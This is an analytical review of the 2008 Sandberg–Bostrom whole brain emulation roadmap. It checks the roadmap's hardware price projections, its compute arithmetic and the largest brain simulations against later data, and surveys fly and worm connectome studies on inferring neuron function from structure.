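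The card therefore provides about 80 billion 32-bit FLOPS or 1.3 billion 64-bit FLOPS per 2007 dollar. The roadmap's projection for 2026, 2.3 billion, was far too low for 32-bit precision and nearly right for 64-bit. Both results fall within the very wide range, from 0.2 to 140 billion, that the roadmap's uncertainty about the decade time allows.

This comparison makes the card look somewhat better than it is. The price excludes the rest of the computer, buyers have often paid more than list price, and real programs seldom reach a theoretical peak. Accounting for these problems could easily lower the card's performance per dollar by a factor of five, which would still leave it ahead of the projection for 32-bit arithmetic but put it well behind for 64-bit.

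In a footnote, Sandberg and Bostrom mentioned a debate about whether consumer graphics chips already delivered a billion FLOPS for about $0.20. They wrote that an emulation able to run on such chips could gain "several orders of magnitude". At $0.20 per billion, a dollar would buy 5 billion FLOPS, about 1,500 times what their formula gives for 2008. The footnote almost certainly refers to 32-bit arithmetic.

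If the footnote's figure was right, however, graphics chips have improved quite slowly since. Going from 5 to 80 billion FLOPS per dollar is a sixteenfold gain in 17 years, or tenfold about every 14 years. Graphics chips are ahead of the 2008 projection because they were already ahead when the roadmap appeared. Sandberg and Bostrom left this lead out of their dates, which was reasonable when few people had run brain models on graphics chips. The lead has made their dates for ordinary computers look more cautious than the trend behind them was.

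A million dollars' worth of RTX 5090s at list price provides about 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOPS at 32-bit precision. That is a twentieth of what level 4 needs, so the corrected supercomputer projection of 2026 has not been met, even with this less demanding arithmetic. The other projection, 2042, could still be met.

### Memory and disks

To hold a level 5 model for $1 million in 2019, a buyer would have needed memory at $0.10 per gigabyte, or $0.125 for the slightly smaller level 4 model. Agentic Sciences' *Memory Price Index* puts the price near $8 in 2017 and 2018, before a fall in 2019, and *4 Technology Curves* gives about $3 for 2024. The 2019 price was probably between $3 and $8. Neither website is a strong source, but no plausible correction would bring either figure near $0.10.

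The slowdown had begun much earlier. *The RAM Index*, which uses an extended version of McCallum's series, finds that memory prices fell by about 36 percent a year until 2010 and by about 15 percent a year since. A tenfold improvement took 5.2 years at the first rate, close to the roadmap's 4.8, and takes 14 years at the second. Sandberg and Bostrom had fitted their trend correctly, but prices stopped following it about two years after they published it.

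Memory prices then began to rise because cloud companies were buying servers with more memory for large AI models, and production had not kept up. In October 2025, the market research firm TrendForce (2025) raised its forecast for that quarter's increase in conventional memory prices from 8–13 percent to 18–23 percent. Evertiq (2026) reported that by February 2026 the firm expected contract prices for PC memory to more than double in a single quarter, the largest rise on record. TrendForce also expected server memory prices to rise by about 90 percent.

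Battlepenguin's *When was the last time RAM was this expensive?* (2026), a personal blog post, reports that one buyer saw the price of a 32-gigabyte kit rise from $86 in September 2025 to $370 the following March, or from $2.69 to $11.56 per gigabyte. One kit is weak evidence about the world market, but broader figures also show a steep rise. TechSpot reported in August 2026 that memory prices were back at 2007 levels, and cited a J.P. Morgan estimate that they had risen more than 400 percent since the start of 2024.

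The 8,000 terabytes of memory needed for level 4 would have cost about $22 million at the September 2025 price and $92 million at the March 2026 price. On the 2008 trend, they should have cost less than $30,000 by March 2026. The roadmap projected that the million terabytes needed for level 6 would cost $1 million in 2029, but in March 2026 they would have cost over $11 billion.

Judging the trend only at the peak of a shortage would be unfair. Before the shortage raised prices, memory was already about 500 times more expensive than projected for 2025, and the shortage multiplied that error by roughly seven. If prices fall back, memory will still be hundreds of times more expensive than projected.

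Disk prices missed their projected trend by a similar amount. A tenfold gain every 3.5 years multiplies storage per dollar by about 37,000 between 2008 and 2024. *4 Technology Curves* gives a disk price of about $0.015 per gigabyte for 2024, so the trend would have held only if a gigabyte had cost more than $500 in 2008, when a whole terabyte already cost less than that. The projection was too optimistic by a factor of well over a thousand. None of the roadmap's capacity dates depend on disks, but storing a scan does. At the 2024 price, the drives for one zettabyte of human brain images would cost $15 billion.

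### Why progress slowed

For decades, engineers could lower the voltage of transistors as they made them smaller, so a chip could hold more transistors and run them faster without getting hotter. This effect, called Dennard scaling, had largely ended by the 2007 workshop, because transistors leak too much current if the voltage drops any further. Clock speeds have barely risen since. The roadmap lists a 2005 brain simulation that ran on 3 gigahertz processors, while LineShine's processors run at 1.55 gigahertz.

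Builders could still make supercomputers faster by adding processors, but each one needs electricity and cooling. Roadrunner drew about 2.3 megawatts, while LineShine draws 42 megawatts, according to TOP500. LineShine is about 2,100 times faster because it uses 18 times as much power and does 120 times as much work per watt. The increase in power is hard to repeat. A 64-bit machine of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOPS would draw 1.4 gigawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, even if it matched the most efficient system on the June 2026 list, which achieves 73 billion FLOPS per watt.

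Sandberg and Bostrom warned in the roadmap that the growth in parallel processing might soon conflict with limits on energy, cooling and space. They cited a 2004 study that expected heat to become the main problem after ten to twenty years. They nevertheless calculated their dates by extending the trend unchanged for decades.

Ordinary computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge. A smaller cell holds less charge, which makes it harder to read reliably, so manufacturers have struggled to keep fitting more bits onto a chip. Three companies make most of the world's memory, so a jump in demand can raise prices for a long time before new factories open. Between 2023 and 2025, the fast stacked memory that AI chips use became about a third more expensive per gigabyte, while ordinary memory was still getting cheaper.

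Sandberg and Bostrom thought that if exponential growth ended, the most likely reason would be a change in the market, such as weaker demand or rising factory costs. They didn't consider that demand might grow fast enough to push prices up.

### What AI data centres provide

The total amount of computing in the world has grown much faster than the price trends suggest. 翁 cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that companies have installed AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, and that the amount they add each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. This is equivalent to tenfold growth every two and a half years, faster than any of the 2008 trends. Much of the growth comes from companies spending more, so it doesn't mean that a million dollars buys ten times as much computing.

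An H100 has a peak speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPS at 16-bit precision. A thousand of them would match the processing demand of level 4 and, at around $30,000 each, would cost about $30 million. Large AI companies already own far bigger systems. All 15 million together would provide 1.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOPS, slightly more than the roadmap's figure for a level 5 human brain in real time.

Memory is a tighter limit than processing power. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a thousand of them hold 80 terabytes, a hundredth of what level 4 needs. Holding the whole model would take 100,000 chips. LineShine has twice the processing power needed for level 4, but its fast memory would hold less than a fifth of the model. Each of its processors has 32 gigabytes of fast memory (Cozma, 2026, *TOP500 at ISC’26*), which comes to about 1,450 terabytes across the machine. The rest of the model would have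 to go in slower memory.

Moving data also limits speed. An H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read through all its memory. A level 4 model advances in steps of one millisecond, so if every stored value had to be updated at every step, even 100,000 H100s would run the model at about a twenty-fourth of real speed. Software can avoid much of this by updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Data movement limits ordinary supercomputers too. On HPCG, a test that depends heavily on moving data, LineShine reaches 22 petaflops, 1 percent of its Linpack speed. Japan's Fugaku has a fifth of LineShine's Linpack speed but almost three-quarters of its HPCG score.

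This is why Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and the links between processors as the main hardware limits for mammal-sized models. Sandberg and Bostrom had part of the explanation, since they found that the time needed to fetch data from memory was improving only tenfold every 18.9 years. They suggested that emulations might need many small processors, each with its own memory. But they treated processing power as a more serious problem than memory, and judging by price, the reverse is now closer to the truth.

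AI companies' demand also shapes what chips can do. Sandberg and Bostrom worried that consumer computing might develop in ways that suited emulation less well, and something similar may be happening with numerical precision. SoftBank's CHIE-4, which uses Nvidia's newer B200 chips, runs 24 times faster on the mixed-precision test than on 64-bit Linpack, while Frontier runs about eight times faster. The newest hardware is therefore good value for an emulation only if the emulation can use lower-precision numbers.

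One byte is probably enough to store each changing quantity in a level 5 model, at least on the roadmap's assumptions, but arithmetic may need more. One byte can distinguish only 256 values, and a level 5 model updates 10,000 times per second, so the change in a cell's voltage from one step to the next will often be smaller than the gap between two neighbouring values. A computer that rounded the result to one byte after each step could lose the change completely.

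## How much computation a brain model needs, and the largest simulations run

The roadmap's dates for when hardware will be sufficient depend on how much computation an emulation needs. Several of the figures used to estimate those dates contain arithmetic errors of a factor of ten or more. Researchers have since run models with as many neurons as a human brain, but none of these models reproduced the wiring of a real brain.

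### The arithmetic behind the demands

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computation a brain model needs by multiplying the number of parts in the model, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to update one part, and the number of updates each part needs per second of brain activity. Levels 5 and 6 divide each neuron into compartments, short segments that each have a single voltage.

| Level | Parts | Operations per update | Updates per second | Product | Printed total (FLOPS) |
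|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10<sup>15</sup> connections | 10 | 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>19</sup> | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| 5 | 10<sup>15</sup> compartments | 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> |
| 6 | 10<sup>16</sup> compartments × 10<sup>2</sup> chemicals | 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> |

The level 4 factors multiply to ten times the printed total. Using the larger figure would delay the level 4 processing dates by about four to six years.

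The level 5 total has a problem with its units. The thousand operations come from the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe how a neuron's ion channels open and close as its voltage changes. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich estimated that these equations take about 1,200 operations per millisecond of simulated time. Sandberg and Bostrom labelled their rounded figure "per ms" but multiplied it by 10,000 updates per second, although a second has only 1,000 milliseconds. If the label is correct, level 5 needs 10<sup>21</sup> FLOPS. The printed total is correct only if each 0.1-millisecond update takes a thousand operations.

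An appendix to the roadmap supports the lower figure once another error is corrected. It describes nearly the same model, with 10<sup>11</sup> neurons of 10<sup>4</sup> compartments each, and gives a demand of 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOPS. That is 10<sup>15</sup> compartments times 1,200 operations per millisecond, not converted to operations per second. The correct figure is 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOPS.

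The same entry lists the model's memory as 1.12 × 10<sup>28</sup> bits. Each compartment has 14 one-byte values, or 112 bits, so the total should be 1.12 × 10<sup>17</sup> bits. The listed figure is too large by a factor of 10<sup>11</sup>, exactly the number of neurons, so Sandberg and Bostrom probably counted the neurons twice. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat this figure as the top of the roadmap's storage range.

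Level 6's figures multiply correctly, but they count operations differently from level 5's. Level 5 allows a thousand operations to update all ten changing quantities in a compartment, while level 6 allows a thousand for each chemical in each compartment. Level 6 also has ten times as many compartments, with no explanation in the table. If operations were counted as they are at level 5, level 6 would need 10<sup>23</sup> FLOPS, a hundredth of the printed total.

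### Updating silent synapses

Almost all of the level 4 demand comes from synapses. Izhikevich estimated that an integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold, takes about five operations per millisecond. At that rate, all the neurons in a human brain would need only 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOPS. The other 99.99 percent of the 10<sup>19</sup> FLOPS goes to updating every synapse a thousand times per second, even though most are idle at any given moment.

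In their chapter on neural simulation, Sandberg and Bostrom give a formula that avoids this. The number of operations per second of brain activity is roughly

c<sub>U</sub>N/Δt + c<sub>P</sub>FNp

where N is the number of neurons, Δt the time step, F the average firing rate and p the number of synapses per neuron. Updating a neuron costs c<sub>U</sub> operations, and delivering a spike through one synapse costs c<sub>P</sub>. Take 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with 10<sup>4</sup> synapses each, a step of one millisecond and one spike per second. With five operations per neuron update and ten per delivered spike, the total is

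5 × 10<sup>14</sup> + 10<sup>16</sup> ≈ 10<sup>16</sup> FLOPS.

This is a thousandth of the level 4 product. The assumed firing rate is reasonable, since Zanichelli and colleagues report typical resting averages of 0.5 to 4 spikes per second in recordings from human cortex and hippocampus. The saving is smaller when neurons fire often, and it does not apply to Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, because their voltages change continuously between spikes.

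### Later estimates

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse neuron needs 0.3 to 4 million FLOPS and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. The lower figures assume a point neuron and the higher ones a neuron with five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments. If human neurons need no more than mouse neurons, 86 billion of them would take 2.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> to 3.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOPS and 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes.

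The lower estimate is close to what the roadmap's formula gives. The upper one is about 29,000 times smaller than the printed demand for level 5, and four differences account for the whole gap:

| Difference | Roadmap | 2025 estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compartments per neuron | 10,000 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Milliseconds treated as time steps | 10,000 per second | 1,000 per second | 10 |
| Operations per compartment per millisecond | 1,000 | 800 | 1.25 |
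| Neurons | 100 billion | 86 billion | 1.16 |

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how many compartments each model neuron needs. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed roughly one per synapse, to represent what happens at each point on a dendrite. Zanichelli and colleagues say that two to five per neuron may be enough in many situations to capture how dendrites interact with the cell body, but that very detailed models could need hundreds. Nobody has established how many a faithful emulation needs.

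A brain model may need more than five compartments per neuron. The 2025 estimates also leave out glial cells, the chemicals that adjust whole circuits, and long-term changes in synapses. Without those synaptic changes, an emulation could not form new memories. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it would probably resemble "a severely confused mind" with amnesia.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), by Joseph Carlsmith of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimates how much computing is enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, rather than how much is needed to model one. His main method gave 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOPS. He thought 10<sup>15</sup> was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is needed at under 10 percent.

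That software would not have to work like a brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, compared the retina with computer programs that process images equally well, then scaled the result up to the whole brain. Such a program can perform the retina's function without having parts that correspond to individual retinal cells. An emulation has to reproduce the cells, including any inefficient ones, so Carlsmith's figures can't show that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPS would be enough to run one.

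### The largest simulations

The table lists the largest mammalian-scale runs and some smaller ones that used more detailed neurons or ran faster. The slowdown is the number of seconds of computing per second of simulated brain activity, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Machine | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | 1,000 trillion | Simple spiking | 27 processors | 4.3 million |
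| Cortical minicolumns, 2006 | 22 million | 11 billion | 6 compartments | IBM Blue Gene | 5,942 |
| IBM mouse-scale cortex, 2007 | 8 million | 50 billion | Point | Blue Gene, 4,096 processors | 10 |
| Benchmark network, 2013 | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | Point | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 2,482 |
| Human-scale cerebellum, 2021 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Point | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 578 |
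| Fudan human-scale brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point | 14,012 graphics chips | 65 to 119 |
| Blue Brain rat cortex, 2024 | 4.2 million | 14.2 billion | Many compartments | Blue Brain 5 | – |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Biophysical | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | – |
| Macaque visual areas, 2025 | 4.1 million | 24 billion | Point | 32 graphics chips | 15 |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | – |

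Software generated the synapse-level wiring in all ten models. The methods range from random connection to elaborate reconstruction, but none of the models reproduces the measured connections of an individual animal or person.

Three years before the roadmap, Izhikevich had already run a simulation the size of a human brain, which took 50 days to simulate one second. It fitted on 27 processors because the program recalculated its connections whenever it needed them instead of storing them. Sandberg and Bostrom called the model "rather ill suited for brain emulation" for this reason. Its wiring was random, so a formula could regenerate it, but an emulation has to look up the wiring that a scan found.

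*Digital Twin Brain* (2023), a paper on the Fudan University model, reports that the 2013 simulation on the K computer, a Japanese supercomputer, took just over 41 minutes of computing per simulated second. The simulated network was a benchmark for testing software. The later cerebellum model on the same machine was based more closely on biology. Its builders took cell densities and layer thicknesses from anatomical studies and made the chance of a connection depend on the distance between cells. They also checked that the model could reproduce the activity behind a reflexive eye movement.

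The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland modelled individual neurons in more detail. When the roadmap appeared, it was modelling a column of about 10,000 cells. Its 2024 model has 420 times as many cells and covers a large part of the rat's somatosensory cortex, which handles touch. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how the team filled a virtual volume with copies of reconstructed neurons, connected them where their branches came close, and removed connections until the density matched experiments. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that the resulting cortex is realistic only in a statistical sense. The team had little choice when it began, because no large map of cortical wiring existed.

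The Fudan team used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of living people to set the density of neurons in each 3-millimetre cube of the model, and a version of MRI that follows water along nerve fibres to set the chance of a connection between cubes. The team then adjusted the model until its activity resembled brain-scan recordings. The correlation between the two was 0.75 across the cortex, and the fitted model also predicted people's ratings of emotional images moderately well.

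However, the model averages only 556 synapses per neuron, while Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10,000. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues add in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) that the model does not store information for individual synapses. The graphics chips that ran it had 16 gigabytes of memory each, which works out to less than five bytes per synapse.

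In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used LineShine, the world's fastest supercomputer, to double the number of synapses simulated. Even 100 trillion synapses is probably too low for a whole brain, since Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 164 trillion for the human neocortex alone. Feng and colleagues also started from MRI. Each cortical voxel in their model contains about 870,000 neurons, so the scan constrains how strongly regions connect but not which neuron connects to which. The synapses never change strength, because the team thought there was too little evidence to model learning across the whole brain.

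Feng and colleagues, like Izhikevich, developed a way to regenerate synapses instead of storing them. In a test covering 0.78 percent of the brain's regions, regenerating synapses and using a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8 percent of the original. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom considered regeneration rare enough to assume that random models and emulations would need about the same storage. That assumption is less safe now, because a random model that regenerates its wiring can run on a machine too small for an emulation of the same size.

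Golosio and colleagues took the opposite approach and stored every synapse. They calculated that JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Germany, could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, slightly more neurons than the human cortex has. Their largest actual run simulated about 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses on 1,024 graphics chips in an Italian machine. They estimated larger networks by building only the part of the model that a few chips would hold, without running it.

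Neuromorphic machines use chips that keep memory next to many small processors and compute mainly when a spike arrives. Intel's Hala Point, installed at Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, has room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, or about 110 synapses per neuron, far fewer than the thousands typical of cortex. Matching CerebroSim's synapse count would take nearly 800 such machines.

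### Small mammal brains "within reach"

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that small mammalian brains "appear computationally within reach". They estimated that a mouse has 0.1 percent as many synapses as a human. The published level 4 requirement for a mouse is therefore 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPS and 8 terabytes of memory. Roadrunner, the fastest supercomputer of 2008, ran at almost exactly that speed. Zanichelli and colleagues give lower estimates for a whole mouse brain, around 10<sup>14</sup> FLOPS and 1 to 2 terabytes.

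The claim was correct for point neurons. The 2013 benchmark simulated 27 times as many neurons as a mouse brain has, and about ten times as many synapses. Simulations with detailed neurons took longer. The 2025 simulation covered only the mouse's cortex, which has roughly an eighth of the brain's neurons, and needed most of Fugaku, one of the world's largest supercomputers.

That run also suggests that the 2025 estimates are too low for detailed models. Feng and colleagues report that it achieved an estimated 7.31 petaflops, or about 800 million FLOPS per neuron. Unless it ran faster than real time, which would be extraordinary at this size, each neuron used at least 200 times the 4 million FLOPS that Zanichelli and colleagues allow. They warn that their estimates cover only the core equations and leave out the other computation a working program does. The Fugaku neurons may also have been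 more detailed than the five-compartment model used for those estimates.

With the same amount of computation per neuron, simulating a human brain would need at least 7 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOPS of achieved performance, about 30 times LineShine's speed on the Linpack test. The 2006 run used an 11.5-teraflop machine for 5,942 seconds per simulated second, and most of the work was on synapses. Scaling up to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses gives a higher figure, 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOPS of machine capacity. Software has improved since, so this is a weak guide to current needs, but it is close to the roadmap's level 5 requirement.

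### Early emulations near real time

In 2008 most large simulations ran a hundred to a thousand times slower than a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom thought this was mainly because modellers chose networks that filled the available computer and accepted long waits for a few seconds of activity. They concluded that even early emulations would probably run close to real time.

*Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) cites a system that ran a model of a small patch of cortex 20 times faster than real time. Modellers can gain speed by using fewer neurons, but this does not work for whole-brain emulation, because the size of an emulation depends on the brain it copies.

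IBM's early simulations ran more slowly as they grew. The mouse-scale model ran 10 times slower than real time, and a rat-scale model with 58 million neurons ran 65 times slower. *Digital Twin Brain* also lists a cat-scale model with 1.6 billion neurons. It ran about 643 times slower than real time for each spike per second in its neurons' average firing rate, despite using 36 times as many processors as the mouse-scale model.

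The Fudan model has the lowest reported slowdown at human scale. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often its neurons fired, so a simulated day would take two to four months. CerebroSim may be faster or slower, because Feng and colleagues report that the main stage of a run took about 48 minutes of computing but not how much brain activity it covered.

Communication between processors causes much of the delay. A neuron's spike may have to reach thousands of targets on many processors, and Golosio and colleagues call this the main bottleneck for large networks of point neurons. Messages in CerebroSim average 357 bytes, but the network is efficient only with packets of several kilobytes. Feng and colleagues combined messages going the same way and used the delay of signals in nerve fibres to send some early. This made the program 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as a version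 with standard communication methods, so there is still room for better software. Near-real-time emulation remains possible, but the simulations so far give little reason to expect it from the first human emulation.

### Raw computing power as the likely brake

Sandberg and Bostrom listed raw computing power among the likely limits on large simulations, but the largest runs have left most of their computers' arithmetic capacity unused. CerebroSim sustained 24.44 petaflops, or 1.1 percent of the theoretical peak of the processors it used. The mouse cortex simulation achieved less than 2 percent of Fugaku's Linpack speed.

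Zanichelli and colleagues attribute this to parts of the hardware improving at different rates. Every two years, peak processing speed has tripled, while the speed at which chips read memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. In the roadmap's terms, these are decade times (the time a tenfold increase takes) of about 4, 10 and 14 years. Memory capacity has also lagged. El Capitan has 42,400 times the processing power of Japan's 2004 Earth Simulator but only 540 times the memory.

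LineShine has about 13,000 terabytes of memory, including its slower memory, which is enough for the 8,000 that Sandberg and Bostrom estimated for level 4. But their figure assumes eight bytes per connection, and the software that Golosio and colleagues tested had up to 25 bytes available per connection. If the software needs most of that, the roadmap's 10<sup>15</sup> connections would not fit.

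Sandberg and Bostrom described communication between processors as a major bottleneck in existing simulations, but their closing discussion did not list it among the factors likely to slow progress. Arithmetic speed could still become the limit if an emulation needs thousands of compartments per neuron. Even the corrected level 5 requirement of 10<sup>21</sup> FLOPS is about 450 times LineShine's Linpack speed.

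Missing data is a more basic limit than hardware for the models built so far. A computer ten times faster would finish a CerebroSim run sooner, but the model's wiring would still be random within the limits set by an MRI scan. Feng and colleagues name the scarcity of detailed recordings as a key challenge, and acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of such simulations and real brain-scan signals. The Allen Institute wrote in May 2026 that emulating a human brain would take something like an entire data centre, and that even with vastly more computing power, scientists might still have to infer what some neurons do.

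## Inferring how neurons behave from how they look

The 2008 plan required modellers to infer from images of dead tissue how strongly one neuron acts on another. Researchers have since shown that they can tell a good deal about a synapse's strength from its size. Attempts to predict a whole circuit's activity from its wiring have worked well in part of the fruit fly's brain but badly in the worm.

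### Two statements about the main difficulty

Sandberg and Bostrom called estimating parameters from images the hardest issue in interpreting scans. They said researchers needed at least a tentative answer to it before they could judge whether emulation was viable as a research programme. Yet their closing discussion named computing power and money for scanning facilities as the factors most likely to slow progress.

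The two passages can be reconciled, because the later one begins "If WBE is pursued successfully" and Sandberg and Bostrom had already called for "a research push" on inferring function in the same discussion. They probably meant that computing power and money would be the main limits once that push had worked. But they had also written that extra money can easily expand scanning and computing, while gaps in neuroscience are "less responsive to investment". By that reasoning, they should have put the inference problem first among the things likely to slow progress. Anyone who read only the closing discussion would have misjudged where the risk lay.

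### What electron microscope images leave out

An electron microscope image shows cell membranes, the tiny sacs (vesicles) that hold chemical transmitters, and a dark patch on the receiving side of each synapse. Researchers can use these features to make some good guesses about how neurons behave. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, 75 to 95 percent of synapses in the cortex have a thick patch and mostly excite the receiving cell, while the rest have a thin one and mostly inhibit it.

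Much of what a model needs doesn't show up in these images, including the receptors at a synapse and the ion channels in the membrane. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a database of cortical neurons with 135 electrical properties, 234 measurements of shape and 51 genetic properties. A perfect structural scan would supply only the measurements of shape. Some connections are also hard to see, such as gap junctions, where two neurons pass current directly to each other across a space of 2 nanometres, less than half the width of one of the roadmap's voxels.

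Silent synapses lack the AMPA receptors that ordinary excitatory synapses use, so they normally don't transmit signals, yet they look the same as working synapses in electron microscope images. Sandberg and Bostrom took this as evidence against inferring function from such images alone, and suggested using array tomography to detect the receptors.

A modeller could instead adjust a cell's ion channels until the model fires like the real cell. This requires a recording of the real cell and may not give a single answer. Sandberg and Bostrom cited experiments in which different mixtures of channels produced the same activity. The mixtures that worked formed fairly isolated groups, so a modeller can't assume that values in between will also work.

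### Synapse size and strength

Sandberg and Bostrom proposed testing whether researchers could infer function from images by using a system whose function they already knew. They would image the system, interpret the images and compare the result with the known function. Holler, Köstinger and colleagues (2021), in *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse*, did this for individual connections. They measured the signals between connected pyramidal neurons in slices of mouse somatosensory cortex, then used light and electron microscopes to examine every possible contact between the recorded cells. Synaptic strength increased linearly with synapse size.

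Earlier work had looked less promising. *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers* cites recordings from rat cortex in which connection strength varied 20-fold but depended only weakly on the number of synapses. The researchers who made the recordings attributed most of the variation to release probability, the chance that a spike makes a synapse release its transmitter. However, the label they used to find the cells hid the synapses' details, so they could count the synapses but not measure them properly.

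Release probability may be partly visible in a synapse's structure. *Mitochondrial Ultrastructure Is Coupled to Synaptic Performance at Axonal Release Sites* cites evidence that this probability rises in proportion to the size of the active zone, the patch of membrane where vesicles release their contents. If that holds widely, active zone size would explain much of the variation that counting did not.

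Holler and colleagues also found that a synapse has at least 2.7 release sites on average, whereas the rat research had suggested one. In the University of Zurich's announcement, co-author Kevan Martin said this lets synapses regulate their strength more dynamically than scientists had thought. A static image may therefore show a synapse's typical strength but not how that strength changes during a burst of spikes, which a model also needs. The study covered one kind of connection in one part of the mouse cortex, so other cell types might need their own conversion from size to strength.

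Fly researchers usually count synapses instead of measuring them. *Synaptic counts approximate synaptic contact area in Drosophila* supports using the count as a rough measure of contact area, but notes that two connections with the same count could still differ in strength.

### Predicting activity in the fly's visual system

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) tested whether wiring could predict the activity of a whole circuit. The team modelled the part of the fruit fly's visual system that detects motion, using 45,669 simple neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The connectome supplied the connections and the number of synapses in each. Cells of the same type shared their remaining properties, which left 734 unknown values to estimate, compared with more than a million without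 the connectome.

The team set the unknown values by training the model to detect motion in video clips, without using any recordings of neurons. They trained 50 versions and compared the best ten with results from 26 earlier studies. Together, the models correctly predicted whether cells responded more to light or dark for all 32 types where researchers knew the answer. They also identified the two families of neurons, T4 and T5, that respond to motion in a particular direction.

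According to the abstract, the predictions needed experimental measurements of "only the connectivity", which slightly understates what the team used. They took the sign of each connection (whether it excites or inhibits) from gene expression data, and predictions of light and dark preference were worse when they left the signs out. They also had to know what the circuit was for. With the correct wiring but random values for the unknown properties, the model still predicted light and dark preferences well but did poorly on the direction of motion.

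Even with all this information, training did not produce a single answer. T4c neurons respond to upward motion, but the 50 models fell into three groups, in which these neurons preferred upward motion, preferred downward motion or had no preference. The groups' average errors on the motion task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the correct group's error was only 0.4 percent lower than that of the group with the direction reversed. Without recordings, such a small difference would be weak evidence for choosing between opposite accounts of what a neuron does. Knowing the real preference of T4c was enough to choose the correct group, which also correctly predicted the behaviour of two cell types that feed into T4c.

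Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, instead analysed the wiring of the same region directly and predicted that six cell types help the fly see shapes. He made these predictions before anyone had recorded the relevant responses, so experiments can test them fairly.

### Signals missing from the worm's wiring diagram

The worm *C. elegans* should be an easier case, since biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate one neuron at a time in 113 genetically modified worms. They imaged calcium, which rises inside active neurons, to detect responses across the rest of the head. Combining data from all the worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Of these, 1,310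 passed a strict test for a reliable response.

The team then simulated the same experiment with a model based on the connectome. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger real ones, but overall the predictions were less accurate than guessing the average response for every pair (R<sup>2</sup> was below zero, where 1 is perfect agreement). Choosing the best possible strength and sign for each known connection improved the fit but still left it poor, so better measurements of synapses would not have been enough.

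Neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they have no synapse with, which partly explains this. Many of these chemicals are neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that had trouble releasing neuropeptides and similar signals. The wiring diagram predicted the mutants' responses better than those of normal worms, though still not well. Some of the missing signals acted in less than a second, so a model can't treat them all as slow changes in mood or alertness.

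Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, mapped where such signals could travel. They started with a laboratory screen of more than 55,000 possible pairings between peptides and receptors, and selected 92 pairs of genes whose products reacted at low enough concentrations. They then used gene expression data to identify which neurons made each peptide and which had its receptor. Even when they allowed peptides to act only between neurons with fibres in the same bundle, the map contained 34 percent of all possible links, compared with 2.5 percent for synapses. Only about 5 percent of the peptide links ran between neurons that also shared a synapse.

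This map shows which signals are possible, but not how strong they are or when the worm uses them. It is still far more complete than the map in *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016), which covered dopamine and related transmitters but only some of the peptides.

### Why the fly and worm results differ

Lappalainen and colleagues tested their model mainly on what each type of cell responds to, while Randi and colleagues tested theirs on the size of the response in every pair of neurons. A model could correctly predict what every cell type responds to and still fail Randi and colleagues' test in the worm.

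The fly's visual system also suits this kind of modelling unusually well. It repeats nearly the same circuit in hundreds of columns, so one estimate can apply to hundreds of cells, and researchers knew enough about what the system does to train the model on that task. Most worm neurons come only in left and right pairs, and the worm model had no task to train on.

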